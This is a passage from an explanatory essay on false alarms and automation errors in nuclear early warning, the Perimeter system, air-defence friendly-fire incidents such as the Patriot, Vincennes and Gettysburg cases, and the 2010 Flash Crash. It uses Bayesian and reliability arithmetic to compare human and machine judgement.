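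Petrov told the reporter David Hoffman that he and his crew were in shock for 15 seconds. He made his judgement less than five minutes after the alarm began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. In Podvig's account, the crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch. Petrov then told the army command centre that he considered the alarm false. Forden and his co-authors wrote in 2000 that he "took no action", but Podvig, one of the co-authors, now describes a report up the chain, as does the Sun Journal, which interviewed Petrov. The report matters because in it Petrov contradicted a warning his superiors already had, rather than just failing to pass one on.

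A high-level commission later found that the software had wrongly processed the signal in difficult lighting conditions. Forden and colleagues worked out that, at the moment of the alarm, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, and on into space would have pointed straight at the sun. They guess that high clouds over Malmstrom may have acted as mirrors, in which case the angle that the designers had chosen to suppress sunlight would have greatly increased it.

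### What Petrov knew

Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He had learned to expect that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. The warning system was new, and he knew it had flaws. He also told the Sun Journal that although relations with the United States "couldn't have been any worse", anyone who launched such an attack "would have to be completely crazy".

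Some accounts add that the ground radars showed nothing. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists this among Petrov's reasons, but notes that the radars would have picked up real missiles only minutes later than the satellites. If the radars gave 15 minutes' warning of a flight of about half an hour, they would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack too. The lack of radar detections could not have told Petrov much when he made his judgement, though it would have reassured everyone soon afterwards. He also told Hoffman that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". The reasons he gave in later years may have been clearer than his thinking that night.

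The computer did have the most important of these facts, since it had counted the missiles. Podvig says the Soviet system could distinguish a single target from a group of targets and from a massive launch. But it treated several launches as more alarming than one, and had no rule to account for the fact that the United States would be unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

### What an alarm is worth

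Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much such knowledge can change the meaning of an alarm. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a real attack would set off the alarm 99% of the time, and that on a day without an attack there is a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. This sounds like an excellent detector. In its odds form, the rule is:

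odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is not)

The fraction in brackets is 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. If the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 100,000, the alarm raises it to about 1%. Counting days gives the same answer, since 100,000 such days would include about one attack, which would almost certainly set off the alarm, and about 100 false alarms. If the chance of an attack was instead 1 in 100, as it might be in a very severe crisis, the same alarm raises it to about 91%.

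Now suppose that a report of only five missiles is 50 times likelier in a false alarm than in a real attack. This divides the odds by 50:

| Chance of an attack before the alarm | After the alarm | After learning that it shows only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1% | about 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | about 91% | about 17% |

Petrov reasoned roughly as in the top row. A general who believed that the NATO exercise was cover for an invasion would have started closer to the bottom row, and a one-in-six chance of nuclear attack would still have worried him. The two men could have disagreed about whether the alarm was real even if they agreed on how reliable the satellites were.

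The rule can also give badly wrong answers if related reports are treated as independent evidence. The five reports came from one satellite, and if sunlight reflected off clouds caused the first, it probably caused the others. A program that treated them as independent would multiply the odds of an attack by 990 with each report. Starting from 1 in 100,000, it would calculate a probability of about 91% after the second report and almost 100% after the third.

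### Giving a machine the same knowledge

A computer could do this arithmetic without a person. If a programmer gave it a prior probability of attack, specified that small attacks are unlikely, and made it treat reports from one satellite as related, it would do the sums better than a frightened officer. The Soviets improved Oko after 1983. They rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, and the following year they apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that the missile fields were always in view from two angles. It is harder for designers to foresee which facts will matter. Oko's designers had thought carefully about sunlight and still missed this alignment.

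Other false alarms show how much the relevant facts vary. On 9 November 1979, somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a massive Soviet strike into a computer at the American command centre in Cheyenne Mountain. Petrov's main argument would not have helped, because the attack on the screens was as large as a real one should be. American officers found the mistake by checking the raw data from their satellites, which showed no launches. In a later American alarm, described in PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, a failed computer chip made displays show two missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts saw different numbers. Officers again checked the raw data.

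In January 1995 Russian radars detected a research rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It looked like an American Trident missile, and unlike in 1983, the small number of missiles wasn't reassuring. Forden and colleagues explain that a single Trident on that path could have been meant to blind the radars with high-altitude explosions before a larger attack. The assumption that nobody starts a war with a few missiles is therefore a poor rule to build permanently into software.

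Engineers can automate checks of raw data or a second sensor, and such checks would have exposed both of the American errors. It is difficult to automate the suspicion that something outside the expected list of faults has gone wrong. But people need the right information too. Norway had announced the 1995 launch in advance, and Podvig thinks the alarm most likely occurred because the notice never reached the radar operators. A computer that received such notices directly might have done better.

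### How much depended on Petrov

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig thinks they exaggerate the danger. Soviet commanders knew that their warning system was unreliable, and alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. In January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Far East ran its computer in training mode while showing a visiting party official around the site. He had not told his superiors, and the General Staff received a warning of a Chinese missile attack. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

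In peacetime the Soviet missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order. If the General Staff judged an alarm genuine, the political and military leadership could issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch possible but did not order one. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate. The Soviet Union had considered launching on warning alone and rejected it, partly because its radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough. So if another officer had confirmed the attack, his superiors would probably have recognised the error, and the worst likely outcome was a preliminary command. In 2000 Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, had called the incident "all but disastrous" and said it was unclear who had authority to launch at the time. Podvig's later account is more persuasive because it explains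 what the commanders would have had to do next.

This arrangement's safety depended on the procedure as much as on any one person's judgement, and governments can change procedures. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig doubts that this describes how Russia would normally act, but says a real move to launching on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

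Petrov's case is also a poor sample of human judgement. People remember him because he was right and the story is dramatic. They have less reason to remember an officer who confirmed a false alarm that a superior then cancelled. Because no real nuclear attack has ever set off a warning system, an officer who dismissed every alarm without checking it would have a perfect record so far. The cases show that people can reject false warnings, but not how often the same people would reject a true one.

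In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. The officers at all but one centre recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow it. This incident is better evidence for human judgement than Petrov's story because it covers many decisions and includes the failure as well as the successes. It also shows the value of having many judges, since 30 copies of one program would probably have all refused or all obeyed. However, the order was only to raise the alert level, and the officers might have behaved differently in a crisis, when they expected such an order.

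### Perimeter

Soon after Petrov's alarm the Soviet Union acquired a system that took waiting further. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation even if a surprise attack killed the country's leaders. KPBS (2009) dates it to 1984, so it probably played no part in the events of September 1983. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, based his description on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, interviewed a former Soviet colonel, Valery Yarynich, whose work Podvig also uses. Their accounts differ in places, but combining them gives roughly this sequence:

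1. In a crisis, the top command switches the system on. In Blair's account, the General Staff does this by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Instruments watch for nuclear explosions and check whether the links to the General Staff still work.
3. If the links hold and between 15 minutes and an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down. This detail comes from Thompson's account, as HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System* retells it.
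4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a protected bunker.
5. If a launch order goes out, special rockets take off and fly over the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting the order to the missiles below.
6. Those missiles fire without any action by their own crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence watched a test of the last steps but did not at first realise what it was. A communications rocket took off and relayed a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

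The main disagreement is about what the people in the bunker do. Blair wrote that a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest is totally automated. Thompson, quoted in Gizmodo's *Russia's Doomsday Machine Still Activated*, says that whoever is on duty makes the final choice. Podvig says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators would have, but that a launch would still require someone to assess the situation. He found a 1985 document in which a senior Communist Party official, Oleg Belyakov, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" was getting too little attention. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig takes this as a sign that Perimeter was something different, and says that the automatic version was never built. Belyakov probably would not have asked for a system that already existed. All three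 accounts keep at least one person in the final stage, though in Blair's that person may have nothing to decide.

Such a system could plausibly make a crisis safer. A leader who receives an alarm and fears losing his missiles, or his life, has a reason to launch at once. If he is confident that retaliation will follow a real attack anyway, he can wait to see whether the alarm is false. Thompson calls Perimeter a "self-deterrent" for this reason. It could have this effect even while it was secret, because only Soviet leaders had to believe in it. Yarynich thought it might also deter foreign enemies if Russia publicised it.

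Assured retaliation raises how sure a leader needs to be before he launches, though it doesn't change the probability that an alarm is real. If a leader thinks losing the ability to retaliate would be as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake, he should launch when he believes an attack is more likely than not, so the 91% alarm in the invented crisis would be enough. If Perimeter makes the expected loss from waiting a hundred times smaller, he should launch only if he is more than 99% sure, and the same alarm would no longer justify it. But the Soviet Union had already chosen to wait for explosions around 1970, long before Perimeter, so the system can account for only part of Soviet restraint.

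Perimeter's instruments might be wrong, or they might correctly detect explosions that were not an attack. RAND, an American research organisation, treats a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war. Requiring both explosions and broken communications protects against many faults, because two unrelated failures are unlikely to happen at once. The protection is weaker if one event can cause both. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single nuclear explosion, assuming it was an accident. But if that explosion destroyed Moscow, it would have met both conditions and killed the leaders who might have chosen to wait.

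Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch could not be known but was clearly higher in a crisis, which is also when leaders would be most likely to switch the system on. Crews at the missile fields had refused a mistaken order in the 1970s, but their successors could not do the same once the communications rockets were in the air, because the signal would bypass them. The United States had a less mechanical equivalent. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

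A person in the final step could prevent some of these errors, but only with enough information to recognise them. Petrov could ask his crew what they saw and telephone his superiors, who could wait for the radars. The officer in the Perimeter bunker, whom Thompson imagines as perhaps "a 25-year-old junior officer fresh out of military academy", would have to decide because the lines to the General Staff were dead. He would have little information beyond the instrument readings that had triggered the transfer of the decision to him.

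## Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988: machine error and human error in air defence

Air defence crews routinely judge possible attacks from instrument readings, something no officer in the Perimeter bunker has ever had to do during a real attack. They watch symbols that a computer draws from radar signals, and may have a minute to decide whether to fire. Some crews have shot down the wrong aircraft, and investigators have compared what the crews believed with what their machines recorded. Most of these cases happened in wartime, but armies also put air defence weapons on alert in a crisis, when a mistaken shot may hit the other side's aircraft.

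### A jet that fitted the description of a missile

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies the objects its radar detects, and the crew see the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. It is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon in the first mode and a supervised autonomous weapon in the second.

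Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, appeared, apparently heading straight at them. They queried it with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that asks an aircraft for a coded reply, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

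The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not query the jet with the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

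The software had followed its rules. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world, far more than Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land fit them. This is a simple case of brittleness, since the people who wrote the rules hadn't considered a friendly jet coming in to land.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, reports that Patriot's automatic mode borrowed its logic from Safeguard, an early American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's computer would have directed intercepts at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost any risk seemed acceptable. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and objects are harder to identify. Early studies that Hawley took part in supported the view that automatic mode was too brittle for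 use against aircraft, and the Army at first advised against using it. After Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles automatically in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on the mode.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

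On 2 April a Patriot system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the interceptor turned on its seeker near the place where the missile should have been, found no missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns.

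The military's investigation gave a different account, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. It found that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, but its public summary did not explain the mistake. Hawley doubts the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. He also thought an Army board was unfair to recommend a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because it was judging him with hindsight. Hawley's version is more convincing because it explains how a cautious order led to a launch, though Scharre notes that Army investigators were still unsure why the interceptor hit that aircraft.

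On this account, several people took part in the engagement, but the missile launched without any of them deciding to shoot. If the jet had belonged to a country that Washington was trying not to fight, this would have been accidental escalation.

### Why the crews did not catch the errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Scharre reports that an internal Army investigation criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, there were potentially millions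 of occasions when a unit could detect a friendly aircraft. Because real attacks were so rare, even a small error rate mattered a great deal, as it did with the Soviet satellites in 1983.

The board nonetheless called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It judged that Patriot had certainly stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none of the nine did any damage. But Patriot engaged only eleven targets in the war, and the other two were the Tornado and the F/A-18.

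Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado's loss. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol, received no IFF reply and had a minute to decide, while monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. They had little to check the symbol against, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. A more sceptical crew might have waited and so saved the Tornado, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

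Hawley is more interested in what supervision demands of people. In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this. They can't stay vigilant for long when nothing unusual happens, and when a computer does most of the work they lose track of the situation and lose their practical skills. They are slow to notice when something goes wrong, and even slower to take over.

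Training could have made up for some of this, but the Army had reduced training time and crew experience after 1991. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that its officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley had warned about such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. He writes that official policy required "positive human control", which in practice could mean little more than having somebody at the console. He concludes that a supervised system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

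After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. Nobody died as a result only because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Army later taught operators to question the system's classifications, but in tests of new software Hawley still saw similar errors when events departed from the script. He doesn't oppose automation, since people could not cope with a mass missile attack unaided, and he thinks trusting the machine too little is also dangerous.

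### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, although the United States and Iran were not formally at war. Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and headed across the Gulf. The crew of the Vincennes mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported.

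Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). It found that the crew had misinterpreted data from Aegis, the ship's computerised air-defence system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them at a fighter's speed, when it was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. They also reported an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14s, but according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show that the airliner sent a civilian code continuously. Another American warship, the USS Sides, had judged the aircraft harmless seconds before the Vincennes fired.

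Official statements then repeated the crew's mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings that the aircraft was at 10,000 feet and climbing, flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour inside the corridor. Iran meanwhile accused the United States of shooting it down deliberately, which the inquiry rejected. For weeks, the United States argued with Iran on the basis of a false account of its own ship's actions, although the correct data had been on the tapes from the first day.

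### Two later shootdowns

On 8 January 2020 Iran expected an American attack, having fired missiles hours earlier at American troops in Iraq in response to the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. An air-defence unit near Tehran then fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off, and killed all 176 people aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days. Its civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the unit had not realigned its equipment after moving, so the airliner's direction appeared wrong by more than 100 degrees. They also reported that the operator could not reach his command and fired without permission. A Canadian government team that reviewed the evidence found no sign of premeditation, but it blamed reckless and incompetent Iranian authorities and considered Iran's explanation incomplete.

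In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, under attack by Yemen's Houthi forces. Its crew mistook two returning American F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired on both. The first crew ejected safely before the missile hit, and the second missile passed just behind its target. The Navy's investigation, described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks. The crew thought that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. After the first report of friendly fire, the watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The investigators concluded that the ship's captain was wrong to shoot, given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's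 *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a lack of joint training among the causes, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy found the IFF software problem across the fleet.

### Which errors a machine might have avoided

Computers are good at processing numbers, storing them and applying a clear prohibition. A computer using the Vincennes's own data would not have classified a climb as a dive. One with an accurate list of flights might have kept count of the jets still returning to the Truman, and one programmed not to fire without permission would not have shot at flight 752.

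Machines are no better than people when the data or the rules are wrong. The Tornado met the written criteria for a missile, and a fully autonomous Patriot would have shot it down a minute sooner. The misaligned radar that misled the Iranian operator would have misled software just as easily. Even aboard the Vincennes, a machine with the correct altitude might have fired if its instructions had been to attack any unidentified aircraft that approached from a military airfield during a battle and ignored warnings.

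Designers can also use automation to limit what people may shoot at. C-RAM, an American system that destroys incoming rockets and mortar shells, marks out a zone around each friendly aircraft into which it will not fire. A person must still approve each target. A similar arrangement on the Vincennes could have warned the captain that the reports he was hearing contradicted the ship's own sensors, while leaving the decision to fire with him.

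### How much harm one fault can do

According to Scharre, a weapon's damage potential depends on the hazard of each wrong attack, which is greater for a large bomb than for a small drone's pistol. It also depends on how fast the weapon fires, how long people take to correct it, how much ammunition it has and how far it can reach.

A hypothetical air-defence launcher has 16 missiles and can fire one every 20 seconds. A software fault makes it classify every friendly aircraft as hostile, and more than 16 friendly aircraft are within range.

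| Kind of control | What the operator does | Wrongful shots |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Approves one shot, sees the result and refuses the next | 1 |
| Supervised autonomous | Stops the weapon after 90 seconds | 5 |
| Supervised autonomous | Stops the weapon after five minutes | 15 |
| Fully autonomous | Cannot stop it | 16 |

A supervisor who takes five minutes to stop the weapon, about as long as the Gettysburg's watch captain went without ordering a halt, prevents only one of 16 shots. The figure for the semi-autonomous weapon also assumes an alert operator. An operator who approves whatever the software recommends every 20 seconds will do as much damage as the supervised weapon in the same time. In both cases, the operator's formal role matters less than how quickly he realizes something is wrong.

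The Patriot cases partly support Scharre's argument. People stopped the shooting after each wrongful engagement, and he is probably right that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down more aircraft, since other friendly jets might have fitted the same broad criteria. But stopping one engagement did not fix the underlying problems. Within days of the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar. Eleven days after the Tornado's crew died, another Patriot engagement killed White.

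### A hundred crews or a hundred machines

Identical weapons can also fail at the same time. Eight American F-22 fighters once lost all their computer systems as they crossed the international date line, because of a flaw that nobody had found in testing.

Suppose a country has 100 air-defence batteries on alert in a crisis, and each has a 1% chance of firing one wrongful shot. The average is one wrongful shot per crisis, whether people or machines control the batteries. If 100 human crews err independently, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of no wrongful shots, about a 63% chance of at least one, and about a 0.3% chance of five or more. If 100 identical machines share a flaw that has a 1% chance of being triggered, there is a 99% chance of no wrongful shots and a 1% chance that all 100 batteries fire.

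Whether human crews or machines are more dangerous depends on how likely one wrongful shot is to start a war. If that chance is 5%, the crews create a risk of war of about 5% in each crisis. The machines create a risk of at most 1%, even if 100 simultaneous shots would certainly start a war, so they are safer on these numbers. If the chance is 0.5%, the crews' risk falls to about 0.5% and the machines may be twice as dangerous. The two risks are about equal when the chance is 1%.

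This is a problem for the view that shared flaws make machines worse in a crisis. Someone who thinks a single stray missile could easily start a war has a reason to prefer weapons that almost never fire wrongly, even if they would all fire wrongly at once. Neither the shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba nor that of flight 655 led to a new war, which suggests that governments can usually tolerate one mistake without going to war. But a handful of cases is too few to tell whether the chance of war from one mistake is nearer 5% or 0.5%.

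A government can call one wrongful shot a mistake and offer compensation, but a shared failure that fires 100 shots along a border looks like the start of an offensive, and it may do enough damage that the victim must respond even if it believes the shots were accidental. An enemy who discovers the shared flaw can also trigger it deliberately, so the chance of failure may rise above 1%. The flaw is also hard to learn from. Over 20 such crises, the human crews would make about 20 wrongful shots, and their leaders would know they had a problem. The machines would have an 82% chance of a perfect record, which would encourage their owners to trust them more.

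The two groups also differ less than this contrast suggests. Human crews do not err independently when they share training, rules and equipment. Patriot crews in 2003 had all learned to trust the same software, and the Gettysburg's IFF problem affected other ships. Machines in different places operate in different conditions, so perhaps only ten of the 100 would detect something that triggers the flaw. An AI model that does not always respond the same way to the same situation would fall between the two groups. An army can reduce the shared risk by using several types of software, or by switching off every battery after the first unexplained shot, provided that the others have not already fired.

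### Normal accidents and the limits of testing

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable over a long enough time, though they may be rare. His theory applies to systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before people can intervene.

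His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for another system hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

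The F/A-18's loss followed a similar pattern. Radar interference, automatic mode, an ambiguous order and an interceptor with its own seeker were each manageable alone, but together they killed White. The standby rule, which commanders had introduced to prevent another accident, also contributed, because it led the officer to think of getting ready and firing as separate steps when they were not separate in the software.

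Perrow's theory can make accidents sound less preventable than they are. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the way militaries buy and develop software is an important and often overlooked cause. Operators who can comment only during the final tests are too late to change the basic design, and they end up with confusing controls and hidden weaknesses. Hawley makes the same complaint about Patriot. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that IFF's poor performance had shown up in many training exercises without anyone properly fixing it, and an accident that depends on such a well-known fault is hard to call inevitable.

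Some organisations do run dangerous machines very safely. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when it introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. By 2003 it had lost one more, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Scharre doubts that many armies could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons, and Hawley says that Patriot units never met them.

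Testing can find common failures, confirm that a known fault has been fixed and show how a weapon behaves in the conditions tested. It is much less effective at detecting rare failures. By a standard statistical rule, if a weapon completes a series of independent trials without failing, its owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. To show that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 encounters with friendly aircraft, an army would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. Even that rate might be too high, since it would mean 200 wrongful engagements in two million encounters.

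The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which the army will use the weapon. An army can add interference, broken radios and misaligned radars to its tests once it has thought of them. Testing how its weapons will interact with an opponent's is harder, because the opponent keeps its software secret. Checking the code instead of the weapon's behaviour would still leave errors. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous checking can reduce them to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines, or 2,000 to 10,000 in a program of 20 million lines, though most might be harmless.

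## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010: automated systems reacting to each other

An army can test its own weapons but not how they will interact with an enemy's. The best-documented case of automated systems harmfully reacting to each other comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares dropped nearly 1,000 points, much of that in under five minutes, and then regained most of the loss. The fall briefly erased about $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), and no economic news explained it. Writers who fear a flash war often cite this "Flash Crash" as a precedent.

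### A sale that sped up as it went

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American trading in shares and futures, published a joint staff report that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduced most of its summary. The crash began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Bad news about European debt had made investors nervous all day, and by 2:30 p.m. orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

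At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". When the company had made a similar sale before, using both people and programs, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes. The CFTC's chairman, Gensler (2010), said in *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* that once somebody had entered the order, it was as if it was "on auto-pilot".

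High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts. These firms avoid holding more than a few thousand contracts, so at 2:41 they began selling too, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. With few other buyers left, they mostly traded with one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The investigators compared this to a game of hot potato. The selling program set its pace by trading volume alone, so it sold faster as they traded more.

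A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how such a loop can run away. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times, counting the first sale. The program's sales then follow this rule:

sales next minute = 0.09 × (10,000 + *m* × sales this minute)

If *m* is 5, sales start at 900 a minute and level off at about 1,640. If *m* is 12, they rise from 900 to about 1,870, then to about 2,920, and keep growing until the program has sold everything or somebody stops it. The threshold between levelling off and continued growth is about 11. Only the behaviour of the other traders differs between the two cases, since the program is the same.

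By 2:45:28 orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price had dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange would not execute them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Buyers came back, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to rise. The selling program kept going until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were recovering. The size of the sale alone therefore cannot explain the fall.

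Individual shares had a separate crisis at about 2:45. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and people had to decide whether to restart them. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market, and some sell orders could be filled only at token prices that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

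### What started it

Later research disputes parts of this account. In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. His orders that day made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders at the time, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading abuses go unpunished* (2015). The economist who had overseen the CFTC's work on the crash said investigators had never looked for spoofing. Sarao later admitted helping to cause an extreme imbalance of orders that day, as the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records.

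Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, because his orders were too far from the market price to have much effect. They had studied every order, down to the millisecond, not only completed trades. They thought the data fitted the explanation that the large sale in a nervous market was the cause. They also found that reports of some share trades had arrived later and later as prices fell, and that the recovery began just after the system started labelling these reports as delayed. They could not tell whether the five-second pause, the labelling or both had brought the buyers back.

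Bart Yueshen writes in *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge) that the true cause of the crash is still not understood. He and Albert Menkveld found that prices for the same shares had diverged across exchanges before the crash, which suggests that traders had stopped linking those markets. They see the large seller as a victim and estimate that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling in a market cut off from buyers elsewhere. They call their evidence for this explanation "suggestive".

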